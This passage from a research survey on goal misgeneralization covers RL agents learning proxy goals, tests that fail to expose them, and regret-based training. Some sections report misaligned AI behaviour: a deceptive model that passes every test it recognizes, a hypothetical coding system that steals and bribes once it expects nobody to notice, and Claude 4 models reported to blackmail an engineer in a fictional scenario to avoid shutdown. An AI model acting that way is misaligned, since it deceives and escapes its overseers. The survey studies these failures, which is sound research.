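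Langosco and colleagues think both conditions are easy to meet, because most real problems require diverse training, and complex environments contain many proxies. But meeting them doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn the wrong goal. Which goal it learns depends mostly on inductive bias, and they expect agents to favour proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that provide feedback more often. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success but produced people who care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible.

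### Coins, cheese, gems and keys

Their main experiments use games from Procgen, a suite that generates new levels automatically. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Training on varied levels had made the agent good at levels it had never seen, but the coin's position had not varied.

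Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made goal misgeneralization much rarer, and more randomization reduced it further. Even agents trained without any randomly placed coins missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have, so they may not have been completely indifferent to it.

Shah and colleagues replicated the result with a different training algorithm. Their agents earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible, which suggests that they mostly hit it by accident on their way to the end. When the coin's position varied within the last 20% of the training levels, the agents learned to find coins anywhere.

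In this replication, Shah and colleagues kept the version of the agent with the highest average reward during training for each of ten seeds. The selected agents still ran past the coin unless training had varied its position, so picking the best checkpoint by training reward doesn't prevent the failure. However, every version within a run may have learned the same proxy, so this doesn't test choosing between agents with different goals.

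This behaviour fits the goal "run to the end", but it would also fit heading for the wall where the coin normally stood. To check, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward and helps train the part that chooses moves, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. Whether a coin was visible made no significant difference to those estimates. One training run had therefore produced two different proxies, and a developer who examined only the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

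In a maze game, the researchers always put the cheese in the upper right corner during training, and the agent kept going to that corner when they moved the cheese. They then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, but the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that, in two of their three environments, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the intended one, while 1% was enough in the third. The 2% figure from CoinRun is therefore not a general rule.

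In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked the way. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek, who ran the 1,000-agent follow-up, noticed that shrinking the images for the agent made lines invisible about half the time and gems only about 20% of the time. Part of the apparent preference for yellow may therefore have come from the agent not seeing the line.

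In the keys and chests game, the proxy is collecting keys, which is a step towards the intended goal of opening chests. The agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. The test had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it tried to reach the keys shown in its inventory display. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it learned to value keys partly because finding them gives more frequent feedback than opening chests.

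### A wrong goal without reinforcement learning

Shah and colleagues show that reinforcement learning isn't necessary for this kind of failure. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten example dialogues. In each one, a computer evaluates an expression with two unknowns, such as $x + y - 3$, by asking the user for both values and giving the answer. They tested Gopher on expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each count.

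Gopher generally asked the right questions when an expression had one or three unknowns, but it asked redundant questions when there were none. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", and when the user replied 6, it answered 8. Shah and colleagues describe its goal as asking at least one question before answering, even though, according to the prompt, the computer provides the value once it knows all the variables.

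Expressions with one or three unknowns are out of distribution, because every example had two. But they don't distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, since a model that always asks at least one question behaves correctly on them. A developer who tested only those expressions would have seen good OOD performance and missed the proxy.

A developer who scored only the final answer would learn nothing even from expressions with no unknowns, because the answer of 8 is correct. In another dialogue, Gopher was told that $u$ was −4 and evaluated $6 + u$ as −4. Scoring final answers would penalize this arithmetic mistake but not the redundant question.

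### Matching the two problems item by item

Shah and colleagues suggest that some failures in image classification can also count as goal misgeneralization. Their examples from earlier research include a skin-lesion classifier that was more likely to report cancer when the picture contained a ruler, and a pneumonia classifier that responded to which hospital had taken the X-ray. This suggests the following correspondence:

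| | Classifier | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the model relies on | A spurious feature, such as the landscape behind a cow | A proxy goal, such as reaching the end of the level |
| Why the usual score can't expose it | Equal ID accuracy: the landscape and the animal predict the same labels | Equal training reward: the coin is always at the end |
| A shift that leaves it useful | A new country where cows still stand on grass | A new level with the coin at the end |
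| A shift that exposes it | Swapped backgrounds, which reverse the feature's meaning | A moved coin, which separates the two goals |
| Simplicity bias | Networks tend to learn simple spurious features first | Agents tend to learn proxies that are simpler or give more frequent feedback |

The match is closest when a shift reverses a correlation the model relies on. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports that classifiers trained with an extremely strong spurious correlation relied on it completely and did worse than chance when it was flipped. The agent that followed a bad partner through the coloured spheres also scored worse than it would have by moving at random. A classifier has to apply the wrong rule consistently to score much worse than chance, because one that had stopped working would score near chance.

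Benchmark shifts often leave the proxy useful. *Spawrious* (2023), a paper introducing a benchmark for spurious correlations, notes that the FMoW satellite test doesn't reverse the correlations in the training data. Miller and colleagues found a very close linear fit between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy on FMoW, among other datasets. An agent that runs to the end of the level would pass a comparable test with new levels but the coin still at the end.

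Brown and Young found some direct evidence of a similar learning bias in agents. Their maze agents learned to value some features more readily than others, with crosses the most influential and black the least. If an agent already valued a feature of its new target, it learned less about the target's other features. They connect this to gradient starvation, in which a dominant feature suppresses a neural network's learning of others. But it's hard for a person to guess which feature will dominate. These agents usually generalized by shape, whereas the agent in the yellow gem experiment seemed to generalize by colour.

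### Why a changing correlation is a warning sign

A simple calculation shows how the correlation could depend on what the candidates have learned. Suppose an agent achieves its own goal with frequency $c$, earns an average reward of $v$ under the intended goal each time it does, and earns nothing when it fails. Its score is then roughly $c \times v$.

An agent that seeks the coin has $v = 1$ wherever the coin is, counting each coin as 1. An agent that runs to the end also has $v = 1$ in training. Suppose that it bumps into 40% of randomly placed coins on its way, so that its $v$ drops to 0.4, and that $c$ doesn't change:

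| $c$ | Score in training, either goal | Random coins, coin-seeker | Random coins, end-runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 70% | 28% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 90% | 36% |

If all the candidates run to the end, their scores with randomly placed coins still increase perfectly linearly with their training scores. A developer who sees this correlation and picks the top scorer gets the candidate that is best at running to the end. If the candidates have a mixture of goals, those with equal training scores get very different OOD scores, and the correlation weakens. If pursuing the proxy does harm, as it did when the agent followed a bad partner, $v$ is negative and the most capable candidates get the lowest OOD scores.

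The slope for end-runners is therefore 1 on new levels with the coin at the end, 0.4 with randomly placed coins, and negative where running to the end loses reward. For coin-seekers, the slope is 1 in all three cases. If the correlation among the same candidates changes from one shift to another, that is a warning sign, because the value of what they learned may depend on the distribution.

A broken correlation doesn't prove that a model has the wrong goal, because a shift can also change $c$, by different amounts for different candidates. Miller and colleagues found a poor linear fit after adding plain random noise to images, which doesn't look like a test of any proxy. In the satellite experiment by Sanyal and colleagues, the correlation was positive with the regional pairing alone and became negative when the training data also had wrong labels. A stable correlation doesn't prove that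 a model has the right goal either, because every shift the developer tried may have left the proxy as useful as it was in training.

### Where the analogy fails

A classifier can make errors without competently pursuing any goal. Langosco and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning allows a formal distinction between capabilities, which roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals, which correspond to understanding the reward. An image classifier gives one label per image, so it has no sequence of actions that a goal could explain. In all four of their image examples, Shah and colleagues list the retained capability as detecting image features, which almost any working classifier can do.

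It makes more sense to say that a classifier learned the wrong goal when a proxy predicts its mistakes. In one example, researchers trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using pictures in which every wolf was in snow. The classifier then answered "wolf" whenever there was snow and "husky" otherwise. By contrast, a broken correlation between ID and OOD accuracy on pixelated images is weak evidence about goals.

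Even among agents, a single score mixes capability with choice of goal. In the calculation above, an agent that seeks the coin with $c = 0.4$ and one that heads for the end of the level with $c = 1$ both collect 40% of randomly placed coins. To distinguish them, a developer has to record what each agent did when it missed a coin. Langosco and colleagues counted separately how often agents died or got stuck on levels like those in training, and how often they skipped a randomly placed coin and reached the end.

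The distinction also matters when a developer tries to improve an agent. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a model of the world and a learned estimate of what is rewarding. A better world model would probably reduce incompetent behaviour in new situations. But if the reward estimate is biased, the agent would also plan more competently towards the wrong goal. Improving general robustness could therefore make goal misgeneralization worse.

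An agent can cause a distribution shift itself, whereas a classifier doesn't change the photographs it labels. Shah and colleagues built a game in which an agent collects apples, loses reward when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields that destroy monsters on contact. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are nearly always present and shields are valuable. In 200-step episodes, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters. The agent trained on 25-step episodes then kept collecting useless shields and gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the period without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

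The agent's own success caused the shift. A more capable candidate might clear the monsters sooner and spend longer in the situation where its goal is wrong, so choosing the best performer on short episodes could make the problem appear earlier.

The image benchmarks also don't include a model that can recognize tests, as the deceptive model could in the hypothetical comparison by Shah and colleagues. A classifier that labels the landscape will also do so in a test photograph, so swapping the background exposes it. But a deceptive model could match the intended one in training and on every test it recognized, so the correlation between ID and OOD scores would not reveal the deception.

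Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined programming system whose learned goal is to get people to click "merge" on its code. The system writes useful code as long as that is the best way to get clicks. Once it predicts with confidence that nobody will notice, it steals money and bribes people to click. Shah and colleagues consider the story quite implausible as written, but they know of no technical reason why such a catastrophe couldn't happen.

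*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves a related result about honesty. Suppose developers train a system to answer questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind. They have no measurement of sunshine, so they can't directly check answers about it. An honest system gives its own best estimate, while another gives whatever answer it predicts the evaluators would accept. As long as the evaluations in training are correct, both can earn full reward. The theorem states that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest system. It doesn't show how likely each outcome is, and inductive bias could still favour honesty.

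### Has anyone measured the correlation across different goals?

No published study appears to have plotted training reward against OOD reward for a large set of agents and also identified which goal each had learned. *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents* (Träuble, Dittadi et al., 2021) is the closest equivalent to the large image studies. It trained 11,520 policies to make a simulated robotic finger reach for a cube or push it. A pretrained network, the encoder, compressed each camera image into ten numbers for the policy.

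The policies trained with cubes of four colours. Their training reward correlated with their reward on other colours that the encoder had seen, but not with their reward on colours that were also new to the encoder. This resembles the image results, in which the correlation often holds under mild shifts but not under stronger ones. But nearly all the reaching policies had almost perfect training scores, and such a narrow range makes a correlation harder to detect. The experiment also can't show whether the policies learned different goals, because there was only one object to reach or push and nothing to separate the intended goal from a proxy.

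Other experiments measured goals but not this correlation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek did not compare preferences with training reward. Brown and Young predicted preferences from training histories, using 57 fitted parameters for 298 agents. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured reward on both ordinary and distinguishing levels, but they mainly compared training methods and training distributions. The bracket transformers come closest, but they are classifiers and do not take actions.

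The claim that training reward won't identify the agent with the intended goal is still partly an inference. It follows directly when the proxy and the intended goal call for exactly the same behaviour in training. It is less certain when the match is imperfect, since small differences in reward could carry some information about the goal. The existing demonstrations don't show how common goal misgeneralization is, because Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce it, and Langosco and colleagues modified their games for the same purpose.

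The missing experiment would take little compute because the simplified maze agents train quickly. Researchers could train several hundred, record their rewards on new mazes from the training distribution, and check whether those rewards predict which object the competent agents prefer.

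## How much can a test on the training distribution reveal about a model's goal?

A proxy goal rarely matches the intended goal in every training case. If one cow in a thousand stands on a beach, for example, a classifier that labels the landscape instead of the animal gets that photograph wrong. The held-out score then gives some information about what the model learned, and how much depends mostly on how common the cases are where the two goals differ.

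### Ordinary cases and distinguishing cases

A small model, invented for illustration, puts numbers on this. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing cases in the training distribution and $\beta$ their share in deployment. Let $c$ be a model's accuracy on the other, ordinary cases and $g$ its accuracy on distinguishing ones. Then

$$\text{acc}_{\text{ID}} = (1-\alpha)\,c + \alpha\,g, \qquad \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}} = (1-\beta)\,c + \beta\,g.$$

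Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.1% and $\beta$ is 50%, and that the developer has two candidates:

| | $c$ | $g$ | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned the intended goal | 95% | 95% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Learned the proxy | 96% | 5% | 95.9% | 50.5% |

The developer picks the proxy-follower. It is almost always wrong on distinguishing cases, but these errors lower its held-out test score by only 0.09 percentage points, much less than its one-point lead on ordinary cases. Such a lead is plausible because a landscape is often easier to recognize than a half-hidden animal.

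The proxy-follower scores higher whenever

$$\frac{c_{\text{proxy}} - c_{\text{intended}}}{g_{\text{intended}} - g_{\text{proxy}}} > \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

With these numbers, the choice flips when $\alpha$ exceeds about 1.1%. If the proxy-follower led by only a tenth of a point on ordinary cases, the threshold would be about 0.11%.

The deployment share $\beta$ doesn't appear in this condition, so the developer makes the same choice whatever its value. If $\beta$ is also below 1.1%, the proxy-follower does have the higher average accuracy, which is the case defenders of selection by ID accuracy have in mind.

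### How large would the test have to be?

In that example, a larger test would only make the developer more confident in the wrong choice. If both candidates instead had the same accuracy on ordinary cases, say 95%, the intended model would have the higher ID accuracy, at 95.00% against 94.91%, but the developer would need a test large enough to detect the difference.

If one item in 1,000 is a distinguishing case, a test needs about 3,000 items to have a 95% chance of containing at least one, since $0.999^{3000}$ is about 0.05. A test of 500 items would contain none 61% of the time. One case isn't enough, because chance differences on ordinary items would outweigh its effect on the score.

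The standard error of a score measures how much it would typically vary from one random test set to another of the same size. Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to use it to compare language models. For a model with accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent items, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. If the developer treats two scores as unrelated, the standard error of their difference is

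$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}.$$

The test needs about 470,000 items for the gap of 0.09 points to equal two of these standard errors. Even then, the observed gap would be that large only about half the time. The developer would need about 930,000 items for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

Comparing the candidates item by item needs fewer. When both answer an item correctly, or both get it wrong, the difference between them on that item is zero, and it adds almost no noise. The variance of the average difference is

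$$\frac{\text{Var}(s_A) + \text{Var}(s_B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(s_A, s_B)}{n},$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two models' scores on an item. The covariance is large when they succeed and fail on the same items. In the example, the saving depends on how often exactly one of the candidates is right on an ordinary case:

| Ordinary cases where exactly one is right | Items needed for a gap of two standard errors |
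|---|---|
| 9.5% (unrelated errors) | 470,000 |
| 2% | 103,000 |
| 0.5% | 29,000 |
| None | 4,500 |

In the last row, the candidates differ only on distinguishing cases, and a test of 4,500 items would contain four or five of those. If the candidates' errors are unrelated, as in the first row, pairing doesn't help.

Real language models are closer to the top of this table than the bottom. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs and found that, on many tests, pairing roughly halves the variance. That would reduce 470,000 items to about 235,000. Language models can also answer the same question differently each time, and averaging over repeated answers removes some of that noise. On a set of 164 programming problems, pairing and averaging together cut the standard error from 6% to between 1% and 2%. The number of items needed falls with the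 square of the standard error, so a cut of that size would make the test 9 to 36 times smaller. An ordinary image classifier gives the same answer every time, so averaging wouldn't help its developer. Wang expects larger savings from pairing very similar models, which would help a developer who is comparing seeds.

All these figures assume that test items are independent, but items often come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, and the test must then be larger. On one reading test, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence. If photographs of cows on beaches came in bursts of ten, a developer would need about 30,000 photographs instead of 3,000 to be fairly sure of including one burst. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that the standard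 errors reported in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

### Where more test data stops helping

A perfect measurement of ID accuracy still might not identify the intended model, because candidates also differ in how good they are at ordinary cases. Suppose that their ordinary accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, about the spread of the twenty cow and camel networks. The developer compares one candidate that has the intended goal with one that has the proxy, and $g$ is again 95% for one and 5% for the other. If their errors on ordinary cases are unrelated, the intended model gets the higher score this often:

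| Share of distinguishing cases ($\alpha$) | Test of 10,000 items | Unlimited test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 51% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 60% | 74% |
| 1% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

A coin toss would be right 50% of the time. At 0.1%, the ID score helps somewhat, but the developer can't be right more than 74% of the time, even with unlimited test data, because differences in the models' ordinary ability are about as large as the penalty for having the wrong goal. At 1%, the penalty is nine times as large as those differences, and the ID score is an excellent guide.

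So average accuracy on a held-out test can reveal a proxy only if $\alpha$ times the difference in $g$ is large compared with the ordinary differences between candidates. In a test of 100,000 items with $\alpha$ at 0.1%, the intended model gets about 95 of the 100 distinguishing cases right and the proxy-follower gets about 5. A developer who knew which 100 items to look at would see this immediately, but it changes average accuracy by only about 0.09 percentage points.

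Rare cases can also matter because deployment is much larger than testing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. A failure rate of 0.1% means a million failures per billion queries, even if deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that a method that simulates deployment conversations has the same limit, because direct testing gives imprecise estimates of how often infrequent behaviour occurs.

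Jones and colleagues learn more from a small test by estimating the probability that each query produces the bad behaviour, instead of only recording whether it happened. They found that the highest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries, so a developer can extrapolate from a small set to a large one. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

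The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and it works only if the test queries give some hint of the failure. A model that goes wrong slightly more often as queries get more provocative gives such a hint. A landscape classifier may not, because its confident, correct answers on meadow photographs are weak evidence of how it would classify a beach.

### What a strong correlation can hide

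The same two-part model shows why a correlation between ID and OOD accuracy is weak evidence about goals. Suppose that $\alpha$ is close to zero, so that ID accuracy is just $c$, and that $c$ and $g$ are independent across a large collection of models. ID accuracy then tells the developer nothing about how a model handles distinguishing cases. If $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_g$ are the standard deviations of $c$ and $g$, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy is

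$$\rho = \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma_c}{\sqrt{(1-\beta)^2\sigma_c^2 + \beta^2\sigma_g^2}}.$$

With standard deviations of 0.05 for $c$ and 0.3 for $g$, this gives:

| Share of distinguishing cases in the OOD test ($\beta$) | Correlation of ID with OOD accuracy | Correlation of ID accuracy with $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.998 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.83 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.45 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.16 | 0 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

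The models are the same in every row and only the OOD test changes, yet the correlation goes from nearly perfect to none. The fit in the top row, with an $R^2$ of 0.996, is as close as the one on ImageNet-V2, although the ImageNet-V2 fit used probit-transformed accuracies.

The correlation is much weaker among candidates with similar ordinary accuracies. If these accuracies vary by 0.1 percentage points instead of 5, as they do among the twenty networks, and $g$ varies as much as before, the correlation at $\beta = 10\%$ falls from 0.83 to 0.03.

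The independence of $c$ and $g$ is only a convenient assumption. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) measured how the two are related on real images. Each of their datasets has a majority group, such as indoor cats and outdoor dogs, and a minority group, such as outdoor cats and indoor dogs. The training distribution is 90% majority and the OOD test is half and half, so in-distribution and OOD accuracy follow the equations above with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.5$. They trained 500 models on each dataset, varying the architecture, settings and length of training.

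When the researchers plotted majority and minority accuracy against each other, the points formed a curve they call a moon shape. The curve was more pronounced on the datasets with a spurious correlation. On those datasets, the two accuracies rose together in some ranges, but in others, models that did better on the majority consistently did worse on the minority. The relation became more curved when the researchers strengthened the spurious correlation while keeping the amount of data and the group sizes fixed. Without a spurious correlation, the relation was linear after a probit transform.

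So the ID score can tell us something about $g$, but whether $g$ rises or falls with it may depend on where the candidates lie on the curve. Liang and colleagues recommend plotting minority against majority accuracy when choosing a model. To do this, the developer must know which cases belong to the minority.

They also tested the label-free check that uses agreement between models. It systematically overestimated OOD accuracy when there was a spurious correlation, as one would expect if the models shared a proxy. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of methods for predicting OOD performance, found that current methods fail on datasets whose groups involve a strong spurious correlation. The failure disappeared when the methods made predictions within one category at a time, which removes that correlation.

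### Why training can settle for a proxy

A developer can select only from the models that training produces, and training has a similar difficulty with rare cases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues formalize this for agents. A level is one situation the agent can face, such as a maze layout. They define a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift as a change from a training distribution in which a share $\alpha$ of levels are distinguishing to a deployment distribution in which a larger share $\beta$ are. The distinguishing levels have the margin $C$ from the definition of a distinguishing case, and all other levels are non-distinguishing. The shift is worrying when $\alpha$ is near 0 and $\beta$ is near 1.

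Real training never finds the exact best policy, so they assume it can return any policy whose expected reward is within some $\varepsilon$ of the best. Rewards are scaled so that the total in any level lies between 0 and 1. Their first theorem states that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, there is a policy $\pi$ that training could return, that is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment, and for which

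$$V^{R}(\pi; \Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}) < \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi'; \Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}) - \beta C.$$

Here $\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}$ is the deployment distribution and $V^R$ is the expected reward under the intended goal.

The proof constructs such a policy, one that pursues the proxy in every level and falls more than $C$ short of the intended goal in each distinguishing level. By definition, it loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels, and it can lose at most 1 in distinguishing levels, so its total loss in training is at most $\alpha$, which is within the allowed error. In deployment, it loses more than $C$ on a share $\beta$ of levels. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $C = 0.9$, that is a loss of more than 0.45, close to the difference in OOD accuracy between the two classifiers.

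The theorem establishes what is possible without predicting which of the acceptable policies training will find, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues say explicitly that they don't model inductive bias. However, training that gets within $\alpha C$ of the best can't return a policy that falls more than $C$ short in every distinguishing level, because such a policy loses more than $\alpha C$ in training. Better optimization therefore helps, but the rarer the distinguishing levels are, the closer to perfect it has to be.

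### Training against the worst case

The alternative they study is minimax regret. The regret of a policy in a level is the difference between the best achievable reward there and what the policy earns:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

Ordinary training maximizes average reward over a fixed distribution. Minimax-regret training minimizes the policy's regret on levels that an adversary chooses to maximize that regret. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret in any maze where the cheese is easy to reach but away from the corner. Even if such mazes were rare at first, the adversary keeps choosing them until the agent learns to go to the cheese.

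By the second theorem, any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax-regret optimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward in deployment, whatever $\alpha$ is. A policy that can see the whole level could act optimally in every level, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ under every distribution of levels, including the one in deployment.

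The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary could have chosen, and it is weaker when the agent can't see everything. Suppose that some mazes have two identical doors with cheese behind one of them. No policy can avoid regret in those mazes. Once a policy's regret in the other levels is below that unavoidable amount, the minimax objective doesn't reward further improvement in them.

The argument depends on regret because training for the worst-case reward doesn't work. The adversary can choose mazes where the cheese is walled off, so that every policy gets no reward. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in the cheese-in-the-corner environment, unsolvable mazes made up around 80% of the adversary's collection for most training distributions, and the agents didn't even learn to handle ordinary mazes. An unsolvable maze has zero regret, so an adversary that measures regret correctly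 gains nothing by choosing one.

They tested regret-based training in three grid worlds, varying the share of distinguishing mazes from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. The thresholds of about 10% and 1% mentioned earlier, below which ordinary training produced the wrong goal, come from these experiments:

| Environment | Proxy goal | Share at which ordinary training succeeded |
|---|---|---|
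| Cheese in the corner | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys as well as chests | About 10% |

The failing agents still did well in non-distinguishing mazes and still reached the proxy in distinguishing ones, so they had not simply stopped working.

These thresholds vary with the training setup. In the dish environment, the researchers marked the dish in six channels of the agent's input and the cheese in only one, to make the proxy easier to learn. When they marked the dish in one channel, even ordinary training was fairly robust at small values of $\alpha$. Longer training also helped a little. At $\alpha$ = 0.1%, ordinary training gradually stopped producing the wrong goal when it continued past the usual 200 million steps, as one would expect from the theorem if longer training reduces $\varepsilon$. But at lower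 values of $\alpha$, ordinary training was still less robust after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods were after 200 million.

The thresholds also matter for selection because a developer could have an adequate test but no good candidate to pick. At an $\alpha$ of 5%, the two classifiers with equal ordinary accuracy would differ by 4.5 points in ID accuracy, which a few hundred test items would be enough to detect. But at that $\alpha$, ordinary training in two of the grid worlds still tended to produce the wrong goal.

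The regret-based methods keep a collection of 4,096 levels in which the agent's estimated regret is high, and train on those. One method only replays levels already drawn from the training distribution. Another, ACCEL, also makes small edits to them, such as adding a wall. In the corner environment, agents trained with each of these methods learned the intended goal when 1% of mazes were distinguishing, and with some methods they did so at lower shares.

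The weak point of regret-based training is estimating regret, which requires knowing the best achievable reward. The researchers tried an exact calculation, feasible only because the grid worlds are simple, and a practical estimate, which uses the highest reward any version of the agent has earned in that level so far. With the exact calculation, ACCEL was robust in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels. With the practical estimate, it did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests. Chests are scarce in that game's distinguishing levels, so the agent rarely earns a high reward there by chance. The estimate is then too low, and the adversary fails to select the levels the agent most needs to train on.

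Regret-based training also needs distinguishing mazes to amplify. If training includes none and the edits can't create one, the agent learns the proxy. When edits could move the cheese anywhere in the maze, ACCEL learned the intended goal even with $\alpha = 0$. That is encouraging, but it depends on someone including the cheese's position among the things edits can change.

In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report that current regret approximations fail to identify challenging levels, and that this problem gets worse in larger environments. Their new estimate does better, especially as environments grow. But they aimed to improve generalization overall, not to test whether agents had learned a proxy goal.

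### When the reward is wrong in the cases that matter

Both the classification model and the regret results assume that the label or reward is correct in cases that distinguish the goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this assumption and acknowledge that reward functions may be misspecified in exactly these cases. If the reward in such mazes favours the corner instead of the cheese, an adversary that finds more of them will strengthen the wrong goal.

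The same thing happens in a held-out test. Suppose that a share $q$ of the distinguishing photographs have the wrong label, perhaps because a hurried annotator also went by the background. With two classes, the intended model's advantage in the test shrinks from $\alpha(g_{\text{intended}} - g_{\text{proxy}})$ to

$$\alpha\,(1-2q)\,(g_{\text{intended}} - g_{\text{proxy}}).$$

At $q = 0.25$ half the advantage is gone, at 0.5 there is none, and beyond that the test favours the proxy.

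Developers of language models often can't write down a reward, so they train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy for what people want, and developers usually judge it by its accuracy on held-out comparisons. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) tested how well that accuracy predicts the quality of the resulting language model.

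Human preferences aren't available as a formula, so the researchers built ten reward models by flipping different shares of the labels in the training data. Each one in turn served as the true reward, and the other nine served as imperfect copies. The researchers then optimized a language model against each copy and measured how much less true reward it earned than a model optimized against the true reward. They did this both with best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates several answers and keeps the one that the reward model rates highest, and with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes the language model itself.

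More accurate reward models tended to give better results, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-$n$ and 0.61 for PPO, but reward models of similar accuracy led to quite different losses. Wen and colleagues also ranked the nine language models and report the average of 1 divided by the rank of the one trained on the most accurate copy. A choice that was always second best would score 0.50, and a random choice would average 0.31. Choosing by accuracy scored 0.63 for best-of-$n$ and 0.52 for PPO, so it is clearly better than chance but often misses the best candidate.

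The experiment probably makes accuracy look more informative than it would be in practice. Random label flips add noise, but they don't train a reward model to follow a consistent proxy, such as a preference for longer answers. Also, as the language model is optimized to produce answers that the reward model rates highly, it can drift towards those that the reward model overrates, so in effect $\beta$ rises after the developer has finished testing.

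*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy can mislead when a benchmark's prompts and answers differ substantially from those seen during training. But when Wen and colleagues drew the test answers from the language model they were optimizing, the correlation did not consistently improve. The quality of the answers being compared mattered more. For PPO, accuracy was most informative when the reward model had to distinguish very good answers from middling ones, apparently because PPO pushes the language model further towards answers with high reward.

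## Do the same limits appear in language models and the agents built on them?

"In-distribution" needs a different meaning for language models. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Then they tune it by training it to imitate good answers and rewarding good behaviour. Nobody knows everything in the pretraining text, so it is more useful to compare tests with the tuning data. Here, a test is in-distribution (ID) if its prompts and tasks resemble those used in tuning, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they don't, even if the pretraining text contained something similar.

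This weakens the earlier results in two ways. A good OOD score may only reflect what was in the model's pretraining data. ID scores are also more reliable for comparing candidates tuned from one pretrained model than for comparing models from different developers.

Pretraining also leaves a model with many behaviours that tuning could bring out, and the tuning data may fit several of them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this by training two copies of a small Llama model on synthetic documents that explained certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The first copy's documents attributed these preferences to a belief in affordability, and the second's to pro-American values. They then trained both copies on the same chats about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, while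 the second endorsed more pro-American political positions. A held-out test about cheese would be a poor way to choose between them, since both sets of documents support the same answers.

A model may also fall back on what it learned in pretraining when the tuning data doesn't cover a situation. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, think this is largely why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Almost all of the models' safety tuning consisted of ordinary chats without tools. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story wasn't named Claude, which fits this explanation.

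### Fine-tuned models and pretraining checkpoints

Direct comparisons of ID and OOD scores in language models are also mixed. *GLUE-X* (2022) found a linear relation overall across models fine-tuned on standard English-understanding tasks, but the relation was extremely weak on two of the tasks, both about recognizing paraphrases.

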